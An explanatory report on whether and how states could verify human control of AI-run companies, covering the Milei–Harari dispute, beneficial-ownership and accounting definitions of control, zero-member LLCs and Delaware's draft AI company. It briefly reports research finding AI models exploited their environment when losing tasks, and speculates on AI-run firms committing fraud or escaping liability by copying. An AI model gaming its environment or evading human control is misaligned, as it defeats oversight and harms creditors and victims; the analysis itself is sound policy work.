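# Verifying That Humans Control a Company: What an International Procedure Would Need and Whether It Could Work

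## Why a state might ask whether humans control a company

A company is a legal entity, meaning an organisation that can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Foundations and many partnerships are legal entities too. Until recently humans managed every legal entity, and company law developed on the assumption that they would. Software can now do much of that work. In 2026 the Argentine government proposed a legal form for companies that AI systems operate, and a public argument followed about who would be responsible for them. A state that lets foreign companies trade, borrow or bid for contracts on its territory may therefore want to know whether any human controls them.

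### Companies, owners and registers

Suppose two sisters, Ana and Clara, want to sell reading lamps over the internet. If they trade under their own names, they owe every debt of the business, and a customer whose curtains are set on fire by a lamp can claim against their savings. So they set up a company, Harbour Lamps, by sending a form and a fee to their state's companies register. From then on, the company contracts with the factory and owns the stock, and the customer with the burnt curtains has a claim against the company.

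Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties in this way. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel 2026), an essay for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, lists owning property, suing and opening a bank account among the rights, and paying taxes, keeping contracts and answering for negligence among the duties. English law has treated a company as a person entirely distinct from its members since Salomon v Salomon in 1897, as the law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes. This doesn't imply that a company has a mind. The legal scholar Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, separates instrumental reasons for granting personhood, such as accountability and easier administration, from inherent ones, such as moral worth. The case for Harbour Lamps is purely instrumental, because having one party to pay, bill and sue is convenient for everybody. Chesterman thinks neither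 kind of reason yet justifies making an AI system a person.

Limited liability is a further privilege. If each sister puts 10,000 euros into Harbour Lamps and the company ends up owing 100,000, the creditors can take whatever the company has, but the sisters lose only their 20,000 and the creditors bear the rest. This attracts money from people who would never risk their homes on a lamp business, at the expense of anyone the company cannot pay. In a general partnership, by contrast, the partners are personally liable for the debts. A federal court in California found that a decentralised autonomous organisation, a group whose members run a common venture through code on a blockchain, could count as a general partnership. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* notes that this classification removed the protection of limited liability.

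Ana and Clara own Harbour Lamps as its shareholders. They appoint and dismiss its directors by vote, and the directors run the company. In a firm this small, the owners are often also the directors, and in this example Clara is the only director. Limited liability protects her as an owner, but much less as a director. Trowers & Hamlins lists the consequences a director can face under English law: personal liability for wrongful trading (roughly, carrying on when insolvency is no longer avoidable), prosecution, disqualification and, at worst, prison.

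A shareholder need not be human. If a holding company buys out both sisters, it becomes the parent of Harbour Lamps, and it may have a parent of its own in another country. The human who ultimately owns or controls the whole chain, if there is one, is called the beneficial owner. Outsiders learn about these arrangements mainly from public registers, the official lists states keep of companies formed under their law. A typical entry gives the company's name, address and directors. Some states also list shareholders or beneficial owners, but many do not. The entry for Harbour Lamps shows that Clara is a director, but not whether she makes the decisions.

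### AI agents in the office

An AI agent is software that pursues goals and takes actions without a human approving each step. It usually consists of a language model run in a loop. The model receives a goal and some information, chooses an action (such as sending an email or instructing a bank through its payment interface), reads the result, and chooses again.

Such a loop can handle almost all the administration of a small company. Clara might first let an agent answer the factory's emails, then agree prices, pay invoices up to a limit, and fill in the annual return for the register. All of this work arrives as text and leaves as text or an online form, and neither the factory nor the bank needs to see a person do it. Andon Market is a real shop run by an AI agent. Once agents make most of the business decisions, Harbour Lamps is an AI-run company, even if Clara still owns half of it and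 could cut the agent off today. A company with no human controller, meaning one that no human can direct or stop, alone or with others, is rarer.

The agent owns nothing in either case. Private law in continental Europe and Latin America allocates liability by distinguishing persons from things, and Ramos-Zaga (2026), in *Agentes basados en IA con capacidad ejecutiva autónoma*, asks whether that distinction still works for agents that act on their own. A company avoids the difficulty because the software is a thing, the company is a person, and the contracts the software concludes bind the company. Much of the 2026 debate was framed as being about "AI personhood", which obscures the fact that an agent can run a business without being a legal person, provided it has a company to run and no human interferes.

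### Milei, Harari and the question of punishment

On 4 June 2026 the Financial Times published an article by Javier Milei, the president of Argentina, and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger. In the passages included in the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026), they promise to keep AI unregulated and propose a new kind of legal entity, the "non-human corporation", which AI agents or robots would operate. Their model is the Dutch East India Company of 1602. Milei traces limited liability, and through it modern capitalism, to that company. For the new firms, limited liability would be "a precondition for their existence", as quoted in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Milei, the Tech Bros and AI Dreams*.

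Two of the proposed terms are hard to apply together. Human shareholders "may participate, but are not required", yet the final beneficial owners must be disclosed, according to *Law, Updated, Plus Machine* (2026), an admiring newsletter summary of the article. If no human holds shares in a firm or controls it, there is nobody to disclose, and an official who receives a blank form has to work out whether the firm really has no human owner or controller. The bill keeps more humans in the structure than the article suggests, as The Next Web (2026) found. Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* dates the bill to 29 May, and a Senate committee was still debating it in August, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026). By July, Delaware also had a proposal for AI agents, Fortune (2026) reported.

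The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper on 8 June, under the title "We must not grant AI agents legal personhood". La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* reproduces long passages from the reply in Spanish. Harari objects first that these firms could buy, hire, invest, litigate and perhaps donate to political campaigns with no human taking part and none liable. A plea against AI personhood on the site of HITRECORD, an online platform for creative work, likewise contrasts such firms with existing companies, which are already legal persons but "still have humans on their boards". Harari's second objection is that AI-run firms would become experts in loopholes and in regulatory arbitrage, the practice of picking whichever country or legal form has the weakest rules. He also argues that fear of prison limits what a human chief executive will do to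 save a company from bankruptcy, whereas an AI chief executive would fear only bankruptcy and might do anything to avoid it.

Milei answered on 18 June in an official communiqué, Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). It makes four relevant points.

- Personhood gives an organisation a net worth of its own, so that people whom it harms have something to claim against. If AI-run firms are riskier than others, that is a reason for recognition.
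- Humans hunt for loopholes too, and nobody proposed abolishing the company after Enron, the American energy firm that collapsed in 2001 in an accounting scandal.
- The same penalties would apply as to companies whose human managers do wrong. A firm that a state can dissolve, or whose assets it can seize, is inside the law.
- Harari cannot have it both ways. If bankruptcy is death to an AI, the AI has more at stake than an executive who risks prison, and will probably be more cautious than a human.

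Harari and Milei agree that an AI chief executive might dread bankruptcy, but they disagree about what it would then do. Milei's guess that dread would make it careful is plausible for a healthy firm. When a firm is already nearing insolvency, however, the threat of bankruptcy no longer deters fraud, because fraud might save the company and honesty will not. A human director in that position is still restrained by the thought of prison. Harari drew on work by the non-profit Palisade Research, which, according to a summary by Trowers & Hamlins, found that models from OpenAI and DeepSeek exploited their operating environment when they were likely to lose competitive tasks. Such tasks are very different from managing a company's finances, but the result does count against the idea that the prospect of losing makes these systems careful.

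Milei's reasoning has a gap that neither man dwelt on. Dissolution deters an agent only if the agent's fate depends on the company's. If a court dissolved Harbour Lamps, the software would survive, and a copy could be running a new company by the following morning. Brakel considers copying the main difference between AI systems and every earlier candidate for personhood, and adds that nobody knows whether taking money from an AI system affects it the way a fine affects a person. Seizing assets is more reliable because it compensates victims whatever the agent wants or fears, but only up to the value of the assets. Brakel expects established firms to use AI entities as a liability shield by setting one up, letting it take risks the firm would not take in its own name, and allowing it to fail.

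Granting limited liability to an autonomous firm would let claimants sue the firm, but it may also stop them from suing several others. Milei writes that he would rather have a net worth to claim against than no protection at all, but claimants can have protection without recognition of the firm. In the California case, they could claim against the members themselves. Under present arrangements, as Brakel describes them, AI systems are tools and the companies that make them are liable.

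Whether human control is worth checking depends on who is right in this dispute. If Milei is right that penalties on the company are enough, a foreign government can treat Harbour Lamps like any other firm, whoever or whatever runs it. If they are not enough, it matters a good deal whether a court could question, disqualify or imprison a human behind the firm. The second view is stronger so far, mainly because of the copies and the empty treasury, neither of which depends on how AI systems regard bankruptcy.

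### From a ban to a check

Some of the participants want a ban. Harari called for a worldwide ban on legal personhood for AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, according to the newsletter post *Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood*, and Brakel welcomes moves by legislators in several American states to prohibit it there. Such a ban would not cover Harbour Lamps, where the company is already a legal person and nobody regards the agent as one. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, came closer to the problem in June 2026 when he remarked that wholly autonomous corporations may be the practice most in need of an international ban, since his concern is how a company runs, whatever the legal status of the software.

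Control is the better target for a ban, but it is harder to observe, and a ban has to be based on something officials can observe. Harbour Lamps would have the same entry in the register, the same bank account and very similar invoices whether Clara or an AI agent was in charge. Milder measures have the same problem. A state might require AI-run companies to hold more capital, carry insurance or have a human whom its courts can reach, or it might bar them from public contracts. Each of these rules works only if someone can tell which companies it applies to. Without such a check, honest firms would declare themselves and bear the burden of the rules, while others could avoid it by staying silent.

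A purely domestic rule would not be enough either, because a business can usually form a company in one country and trade through it in another. In his article, Milei offered AI firms "the most attractive legal and fiscal environment" that Argentina could devise. A government competing for such firms has little reason to look closely at who runs them. Harari worried about the resulting regulatory arbitrage, in which a company leaves the stricter country but keeps selling to that country's citizens from abroad.

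Harbour Lamps was formed under the law of one state, the registering state, and is listed on its register. It now wants to lease a warehouse and open a bank account in another, the verifying state, which forbids companies with no human controller or attaches conditions to them. Since the sisters sold out, the shares have belonged to a foundation in a third country. The verifying state's officials have a certificate of registration, the name of a director they have never met, and the foundation's address. The records that would help them are mostly abroad. The director may be a figurehead, a real human who is formally in charge but decides nothing. The officials could make their rule worthless by being too trusting, or shut out an ordinary lamp business that happens to be owned by a foundation by being too suspicious.

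No agreed procedure for settling such a case came up in the 2026 dispute. Milei's communiqué describes none, and Trowers & Hamlins mention cross-border coordination among regulators only as one of several possible developments. This is weak evidence that no procedure exists, since none of these writers was looking for one. But the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* reported that no country had yet put a comprehensive framework for fully autonomous companies into effect, so there has been little occasion to write such a procedure.

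International bodies have worked on related problems. The OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy economies, logged the quarrel in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards as *Harari Warns of Risks in Milei's Proposal to Grant Legal Personhood* (2026). The entry carries a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects states to ensure that their authorities can identify companies' beneficial owners. Its standard is the closest to a starting point, but it is meant to find the humans behind a company, and a person can own all of Harbour Lamps without directing any of it. In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a model law on automated contracting. Its default rule treats an automated system's action, between the contracting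 parties, as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose. If Harbour Lamps uses the system, the rule attributes the action to the company.

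## What counts as human control

If the officials holding Harbour Lamps' certificate asked the foundation whether a human controls the company, the foundation could truthfully say yes for very different reasons. Clara might still be the director, a retired lawyer might sit on the foundation's board, or someone's nephew might receive the profits. The officials cannot apply their rule until it specifies which kind of connection to the company counts as control.

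### Six tests

A human may own an entity, hold formal authority over it, make its decisions, be able to stop or redirect it, benefit from it, or be liable for it. All six were true of Ana and Clara when they started out, as is usual for founders of small companies. An AI agent makes it much easier to separate these roles.

Ownership leaves the clearest records, in share registers and in the deeds of any foundation in the ownership chain. But an owner may have no control over the company and get nothing from it. Ana, for example, could own shares that carry no votes, pay no dividends and cannot be transferred. Someone can also control a company they don't own. The Tax Justice Network, a group that campaigns against financial secrecy, gives the example of John, who sets up Company A, which sets up and owns Company B. John then transfers his shares in A to B. The companies now own each other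 and no human appears in the ownership chain, but John still manages the bank accounts, signs the contracts and makes the key decisions.

Formal authority is an office or power that the law recognises, such as a directorship or a signature that the bank accepts. The evidence for it is the register entry, the articles, the minutes and the bank mandate. A figurehead has formal authority but little real control, as Clara would if she signed whatever the agent prepared and didn't know the passwords. She would usually be liable too, but liability would matter little if she lived beyond the reach of the courts or had no assets worth seizing.

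To learn who makes the decisions, officials need the agent's logs, the emails and the instructions to the bank, none of which are held in any register. Suppose Harbour Lamps, on the agent's initiative, hires a freelance designer to choose each season's lamps for a fixed fee. She makes real business decisions, but she owns no shares, holds no office and isn't liable for any of the company's debts. If she tries to change the company's course, the agent can let her contract lapse.

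Whoever can cut off the agent's access to the money, shut down its servers or vote in new management can stop or redirect the company. A demonstration is better evidence of this power than a document. In a successful demonstration, someone orders the agent to halt, and trading stops and does not resume from another account. But if this power were enough to count as control, every company would be under human control. A judge can dissolve Harbour Lamps, a bank can freeze its account, and a technician at the hosting firm can unplug its server, but none of them controls the company. The power should also come with a position in the company's own structure, and its holder should be free to use it for their own reasons.

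Bank statements, dividend records and the use of company property show who benefits from a company, but benefit is easy to manufacture. If an agent sends 100 euros a month to a pensioner abroad, the company has a human beneficiary, who may never have heard of it. Liability comes from a statute, a guarantee or a partnership agreement, and enforcing it depends on whether the person has assets and lives where a court can reach them. A guarantor can be liable for all of a company's debts without owning it, running it or earning anything from it.

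A rule against uncontrolled companies most needs to test whether a human can stop or redirect the company, because this separates AI-run companies that a human still controls from those that no human controls. Testing who makes the decisions only separates AI-run companies from ordinary ones. Who owns the company, holds office in it, benefits from it or is liable for it matters for other reasons. These facts give a state someone to question, tax or sue, and they offer clues to who really holds power.

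### Definitions already in use

A procedure would probably borrow from existing legal definitions of control, though nobody wrote them with software in mind. FATF defines a beneficial owner as any natural person, meaning a human being, who has a controlling share or control by other means. Its glossary includes anyone who exercises "ultimate effective control". To apply this term, an investigator has to follow the chain of companies to its end ("ultimate") and look beyond the paperwork ("effective"). Neither word specifies how much influence is enough. Under the FATF Recommendations (2012, last updated June 2026), each country implements the standard through measures suited to its circumstances.

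The European Union has filled in much more. Its Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, available on EUR-Lex, will apply from July 2027. It defines control as "the possibility to exercise, directly or indirectly, significant influence and impose relevant decisions" inside the entity. Companies must look for control "via other means" alongside ownership, even when they have already found an owner. Four powers always count:

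- a majority of the votes, including one that several people hold by acting together;
- the right to appoint or remove most of the board;
- relevant veto or decision rights that come with a share;
- the power to decide how the entity distributes profits, or to shift its assets.

Agreements, family relationships and nominee arrangements may count as well, depending on the entity.

Under the US Corporate Transparency Act, a beneficial owner is anyone who, directly or indirectly, "exercises substantial control" over a company or owns at least a quarter of it, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *FinCEN issues final regulations* (2022). Under the detailed rule, in eCFR's *Reports of beneficial ownership information* (2024), people have substantial control if they serve as a senior officer, have authority to appoint or remove a senior officer or most of the board, direct or substantially influence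 important decisions, or have any other form of substantial control. Greenleaf Trust's *Corporate Transparency Act* (2025) criticizes this definition as so broad that companies must guess whom to report.

FinCEN, the Treasury bureau responsible for the rule, excluded outside professionals who give ordinary arm's-length advice. In a passage that appears in Money Laundering News' *Second Post in a Two-Post Series on the CTA Implementing Regulations*, it explains that such advice does not give them substantial control because the officers and board still decide. The same reasoning would cover a director who consults an AI system and then decides for herself.

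The American definition now applies to far fewer companies. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently ended reporting for US companies and US persons (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Only foreign entities registered to do business in the United States must still report (Resnikoff, Barganz and colleagues, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, 2026). Harbour Lamps would have to report if it registered there.

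Accountants have their own definition of control, which they use to decide when a parent company must include a subsidiary in its accounts. Under the international standard IFRS 10, which the Australian standard-setter AASB issues in a local edition, an investor controls a company only if it has power over the company, exposure or rights to returns that vary with the company's performance, and the ability to use that power to affect those returns. Power means "existing rights that give it the current ability to direct the relevant activities", which are those that significantly affect the returns. A record of having given directions helps to show power but does not prove it. Someone with purely protective rights, such as a lender who may seize the stock after a default, does not have power in this sense. A manager also does not control a company by exercising rights that someone else has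 delegated to him.

All of these texts treat control largely as an ability. The EU writes of a "possibility" and IFRS 10 of a "current ability", and the American rule on foreign investment, in eCFR's *Control*, covers power "whether or not exercised". Clara could leave every decision to the agent for years and still control Harbour Lamps, provided she could take over tomorrow. The texts differ on whether holding an office is enough for control and whether control requires a stake in the results. Under the American reporting rule, a senior officer has substantial control simply by holding the post, even if he does no work. IFRS 10 requires a stake in the results, so an unpaid director with no shares would not control a company that she runs alone.

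Accountants and states would also treat an emergency switch differently. If Clara can turn the agent off in a crisis but cannot otherwise direct it, her right looks protective, and an accountant would probably conclude that she does not control the company. A state that fears runaway firms may care about little except the switch. An international agreement would have to choose between requiring a human who can direct a company and accepting one who can only halt it.

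The EU and American rules on nominees do not account for a figurehead director who takes all his orders from an AI agent. The EU regulation defines a formal nominee arrangement as one in which a natural person or legal entity instructs the nominee, and an AI agent is neither. The director is therefore not formally a nominee under it unless some person directs the software. The American rule exempts a nominee from being reported as the beneficial owner when he acts for another individual. An AI agent is not an individual, so the director may have to report himself as the owner.

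### Tracking and tracing

A person can have every legal power over a system and still be unable to use those powers sensibly. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* observes that involving a human does not make the human effective, particularly when the system works too fast and at too large a scale for anyone to follow. Critics of autonomous weapons began to demand "meaningful" human control for this reason. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) turned the demand into two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

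Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie in between. The result must be right, and it must change when the reasons or the facts change. For example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but somebody then noticed that it was relying on snow in the background. Similarly, Harbour Lamps' agent might withdraw a lamp that catches fire, as Clara would want, but only because refunds are expensive. If refunds became cheap, the agent would put the lamp back on sale. To test for tracking, officials could have Clara give an instruction that costs the company money and see whether the agent carries it out.

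Tracing requires at least one human, among those who design or use the system, who is in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for it. The same person must meet both parts of this requirement. It is modeled on the drunk driver, who could not drive properly at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where nobody meets the requirement, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, while the commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In a commercial version, the developer might know how its model fails but disclaim liability in the terms of service, while Clara knows that she answers for the company but thinks the model is as dependable as a calculator.

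The conditions are less useful for deciding which human controls a company than for testing someone who already claims to control it. A system may track the reasons of its designers or of legislators, and its actions may trace back to a designer, so an AI-run company might satisfy both conditions because of engineers who don't know the company exists. States may also disagree about which moral reasons are relevant. Someone can also have meaningful control and use it for bad purposes, as when a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended their account to self-driving cars, but not to companies.

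### Four ways to put AI into a company

In May 2025 Andres Knobel, the lead researcher on beneficial ownership at the Tax Justice Network, distinguished four situations. His discussion focuses on ownership, control and benefit. The entries below extend it to all six tests.

| Situation | Human owner | Human in formal authority | Human decides | Human can stop it | Human benefits | Human is liable |
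|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human controls the company behind a fake identity made with AI | Yes, hidden | Only an invented person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if found |
| A human controls the company, and AI automates its registration | Yes | Yes, or a nominee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on office and conduct |
| A human registers the company, and AI controls it | Usually | Usually, on paper | No | Depends on the powers kept | Usually | Depends on office and conduct |
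| AI registers the company and controls it | None, or a false name | None, or a false name | No | Perhaps nobody | Perhaps whoever gave the prompt | Unclear |

Knobel regards fake identities and automated registration as variations on familiar problems. A fake identity serves the same purpose as a nominee, except that the person does not exist. Automated registration resembles the existing trade in shelf companies, which are formed in bulk and sold later. The difficulty starts when AI makes the decisions with substantial autonomy, in ways that even its developers cannot always predict, explain or control. Knobel argues that a founder with no technical background who merely paid for such a service could not reasonably count as a controller, because the founder would have no actual influence over what the company does.

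This goes too far, because shareholders control a company without being able to predict or explain everything its human chief executive does. They keep control because they can dismiss the executive. A founder who can cancel the AI service and appoint a human manager has the same power, and under the wording of the EU regulation and IFRS 10, that power counts even if the founder never uses it. The third row of the table therefore includes both companies whose founder kept this power and companies whose founder gave it away. Their register entries would probably look the same.

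In the fourth situation, a human may only have asked an open-source AI to make money, and the AI then decides to set up companies. The link between the human and the company can be even weaker. In *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025), Knobel imagines an agent whose only task is to design the most appealing shoe, and it starts selling shoes to find out whether it has succeeded.

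### Following the money, and the blame

As a remedy, the Tax Justice Network proposes counting any human who benefits from the company, especially financially, as a beneficial owner. Knobel reasons that as long as people use AI for their own advantage, they will try to collect the gains. Colombia already considers benefits, such as the right to receive dividends, when identifying beneficial owners. Registers would have to record assets, bank accounts and payments as well as passports, and the law could make the people identified in them liable for harm.

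The Tax Justice Network argued for a benefit test well before AI entered the discussion. Its *Glossary Proposals to reform Recommendation 25* (2022) would have extended FATF's definition for trusts to people who obtain, or may obtain, a benefit. Its companion response, *No, the proposals are not enough* (2022), shows that this might include anyone whose tuition fees or credit card bills the trust pays, or who uses its house or yacht. A benefit test is a good way to uncover a hidden owner who lives off a trust, but as a test of control it includes far too many people, such as the pensioner with her 100 euros.

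Dean Ball, who raised the idea of an international ban on wholly autonomous corporations, thinks the important thing is that some human is liable for the company and also benefits from it. This requirement addresses the case of the pensioner, who would be unlikely to accept responsibility for a lamp company's debts in return for 100 euros a month. It also gives somebody a reason to check the lamps' wiring. But it tests only incentives, and a person with strong incentives to control the agent may still have no way to stop it.

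Suppose Harbour Lamps keeps all its profits. If Ana still has ordinary shares, she gets richer as the company grows, even though she receives no money. The EU's definition of an ownership interest includes rights to profits, to other internal resources and to whatever remains on liquidation, so she meets a benefit test that counts rights as well as payments. But if the shares belong to a foundation whose sole purpose is to expand the business, no human has any such right, and the agent spends the surplus on stock, servers and subsidiaries. Nobody then meets the benefit test, and Ball's criterion fails too, even if a human has guaranteed every debt.

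The lack of a private beneficiary may be a useful warning sign because it is unusual for a business, but it doesn't prove that humans have lost control. For example, a museum shop has no private beneficiary if its unpaid trustees put all the takings back into the museum, but the trustees can still close it whenever they like.

Someone can also benefit without being paid. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, cites the economist Tyler Cowen's question of why anyone would own an AI and pay tax on it when they could program it to do their bidding, renounce ownership and use its services tax-free. One of Fagan's own examples is an algorithm that prepares simple tax returns, which its founder could give away and still use for life. However, it would be hard to write a rule that covers the founder without also covering all the other customers.

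Liability is easier to supply, because a legislature can assign it. Knobel proposes in ACAMS Today that every company should have a "minimum human", preferably resident in the country of incorporation, whose existence an official or licensed professional confirms in person. This person would be accountable when no other human is involved, or when the only involvement is a remote and unrelated prompt. Victims would then have someone to pursue, and the minimum human would have good reason to worry about what the company does. But liability does not give this person access to the company's bank account. Unless the law also gives them the power to halt the agent, they take the blame for a company that no human controls. A state can reasonably impose liability and benefit as conditions on AI-run companies, but it should check them separately from control.

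### Entities with no single controller

A test that required one controlling human would fail many ordinary organisations. In a large listed company, the biggest shareholder may hold only a few per cent of the votes. Under IFRS 10, investors control a company collectively when they must act together to direct it and none of them controls it individually. Scattered shareholders seldom act together in that sense, but they can replace the board at a general meeting, and between meetings the directors can run the business or close parts of it.

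Under the EU regulation on EUR-Lex, an entity that has exhausted all means of identifying its beneficial owner files a statement that it has none or could not determine one. It must give its reasons and the details of its senior managers. Listed companies are exempt from this duty only under narrow conditions. A company that humans plainly run can therefore lawfully report no beneficial owner, so officials cannot treat such a report as evidence that an AI is in charge. An AI-run company could file the same statement and list a figurehead as its senior manager.

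Foundations have no owners, so the EU regulation counts their founders, the members of their management and supervisory bodies, their beneficiaries and anyone else who controls them. This produces many names, possibly including a founder who gave up all influence over the foundation decades ago. For the foundation above Harbour Lamps, the officials would do better to ask who can replace its board, and whether that board can replace Clara and shut off the agent.

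A trust is usually an arrangement rather than a legal entity. A settlor hands property to a trustee, who manages it for the beneficiaries, sometimes supervised by a protector who can intervene. The EU counts all of them as beneficial owners, along with anyone else who has ultimate control. If a company fills one of these roles, its beneficial owners count too. The trustee normally makes the decisions, the beneficiaries receive the money and the settlor may have written the rules, so a trust can pass most of the six tests with a different human for each. If the trustee is an AI-run company, the search for a human in control moves to whoever can remove it.

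State-owned firms have no private owner. Ministers and officials direct them only while they hold office, so it can be obvious that humans are in control even though the people in charge may change after an election. The EU exempts bodies governed by public law from its reporting duties for legal entities. This exemption is sensible for tracing private wealth, but it would be a poor model for checking human control if a government ever handed a public enterprise to an AI agent.

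A founder who set the goals and then left is harder to classify. Suppose Clara tells the agent to sell safe lamps and reinvest everything, then gives up her directorship, her shares and the passwords. Knobel would still count a human as the controller of a smart contract, a program that carries out fixed terms automatically, such as buying gold below one price and selling it above another. He compares this human to a settlor whose instructions govern a trust. The comparison weakens when the agent has to work out what "safe" means and which suppliers to trust. The company's conduct may still trace back to Clara, because she knew what she was leaving behind. But it no longer tracks her reasons, since changing her mind about reinvestment would have no effect, so she does not control Harbour Lamps, though she may bear responsibility for it.

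Owners can also disappear by accident. Fagan describes an automated newsletter that would keep publishing and collecting payments if all record of its owners were lost. For untraceable systems on rented servers, he suggests giving ownership to the first party who gains decrypted access and takes custody. That would restore human control if the new owner could direct the system.

### Some human, or this human

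"Humans control this company" can mean that some person or group, whoever they are, can direct or stop it, or that a particular person, such as Clara, can. These two claims need different evidence. The minutes of a shareholders' meeting that removed the board are good evidence that humans control a listed company, even if nobody can say which shareholders decided the vote. To show that Clara controls Harbour Lamps, the officials need to know that she exists, that the person they are dealing with is Clara, and that the agent obeys her and not merely someone who uses her account.

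To enforce a ban on companies with no human controller, officials only need to know that some human controls the company, but to enforce a rule that relies on the fear of prison, they need to know who. If they discover that Clara is a figurehead, they have learned little about whether someone else controls Harbour Lamps, because a man like John may be giving the agent its orders. To establish that no human controls the company, they would have to rule out every possible controller, including people who are hiding, and a company with a well-hidden owner looks much the same from outside as one with no owner. It is more practical to ask the company to produce someone who can make the agent stop than to ask officials to prove that nobody can.

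## Laws that allow or forbid a company with no human in charge

The law of the state where Harbour Lamps is registered determines whether the company needs a human anywhere in its structure. That law settles who may own a company, who may manage it, and what happens when nobody is left. Delaware's corporation statute allows only natural persons as directors. The British Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person, and a GmbH, the usual form for a small German firm, can have only human managing directors. Clara meets all three requirements by accepting the post, even if she is only a figurehead. These laws therefore ensure that a human has formal authority, but not that this person can stop the company.

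Limited liability companies are looser, and the argument about companies without humans began there.

### The company that nobody owns

The limited liability company, or LLC, is an American form with very free internal rules. Its owners, the members, write an operating agreement that can replace most of what the statute would otherwise provide. In 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, suggested in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that this freedom might let software run a company with no owners at all. If Clara followed his method, she would take four steps:

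1. She forms an LLC with herself as the only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company acts as a particular piece of software determines.
3. She transfers money and other property to the company.
4. She withdraws, and the company carries on under the agreement without any members.

The software gets the use of a legal person without becoming one.

Steps one to three are fairly safe. One person can form an LLC. An agreement that binds a company to a computer's output is odd but not very different from a lease that ties the rent to a price index. Where a statute requires a person's signature, the company can hire someone to sign.

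Step four is the doubtful one. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that many states have adopted with changes, dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern treats this as a default rule. The act does not list it among the provisions that an operating agreement may not alter, so Clara could override it in the agreement before she leaves. Critics, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, replied that such a company would have to dissolve anyway, or that courts would find some way to refuse it. An operating agreement is an agreement among members, and the legislators who gave members so much freedom were presumably not thinking of companies without any.

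Bayern replied in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that his critics were relying on intuitions about robot rights, which have little bearing on the subject. Courts apply business statutes as written, even when the results are strange, and a company that follows software gives the software no rights of its own.

His reading of the wording is the stronger one. A company without members cannot be a contradiction in terms if the act lets one exist for three months. But he is also predicting what judges will do, and no court had decided the question when he wrote. The first case will probably involve a company that has injured someone and has nobody to answer for it, which would make a judge less willing to accept a literal reading. A careful lawyer could tell Clara little more than that step four might work in some states.

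Bayern had another design to avoid dissolution, in which two LLCs are each other's only member. Both then have a member, so the 90-day countdown to dissolution never starts. John's two companies in the Tax Justice Network's example are arranged the same way, except that in Bayern's design no human remains.

Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, extended the argument in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), contending that algorithms could lawfully have exclusive control of most kinds of legal entity in most countries. He warned that such entities would prosper first in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to imprison would give them their greatest advantage over human competitors, and that they could move quickly from one state's law to another's. He argued that governments, especially American ones, could not tell which of the entities they had chartered lacked a human controller, and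 that governments competing for registrations would find it almost impossible to regulate the matter alone.

"Lawfully" is too strong for some of these countries. English law requires directors to exercise independent judgment, so Clara would breach her duty if she obeyed the agent in everything, even if the register were in order. LoPucki's claim that governments don't know who controls their companies has held up better. The United States began collecting that information, but in August 2026 it permanently stopped requiring it from American companies.

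Step four also matters less to a verifying state than the attention it has received suggests. Someone who wants software to run a company undisturbed can avoid the legal risk altogether by leaving a member in place and paying them a small sum each year to do nothing.

### Organisations governed by code

Some legislatures have created special legal forms for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), the blockchain ventures that a California court was prepared to treat as general partnerships. Vermont allowed blockchain-based LLCs in 2018. Wyoming's 2021 statute, as first passed, let a smart contract manage a DAO as long as somebody could update the contract. It also dissolved any DAO that approved no proposal and took no action for a year. The Marshall Islands adopted a DAO law in 2022.

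These laws give limited liability to a group of people who vote with tokens, and they let the group automate much of how it carries out its votes. A DAO whose holders still vote is under human control in the same way as a listed company with scattered shareholders. A DAO whose code executes everything and whose holders have lost interest is closer to Bayern's company. Quinn (2026) observes in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that Delaware's proposal differs from the state laws on DAOs because it would specifically let AI agents serve as company managers.

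### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, according to Quinn, so officials almost anywhere may encounter a new type of company that the state creates. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), in its draft of 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC). An AIC could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state may waive some of its ordinary rules. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice would decide which applicants to admit.

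An AIC has exactly one member. The definition of a member covers a living human being and four kinds of Delaware entity (corporations, limited partnerships, statutory trusts and LLCs), but for now a human cannot be the member. The successful applicant to the sandbox has to become the member, only an entity may apply, and the draft's definition of an entity excludes individuals. So Clara could not form an AIC herself. She would have to set up an ordinary Delaware LLC and have the LLC form the AIC.

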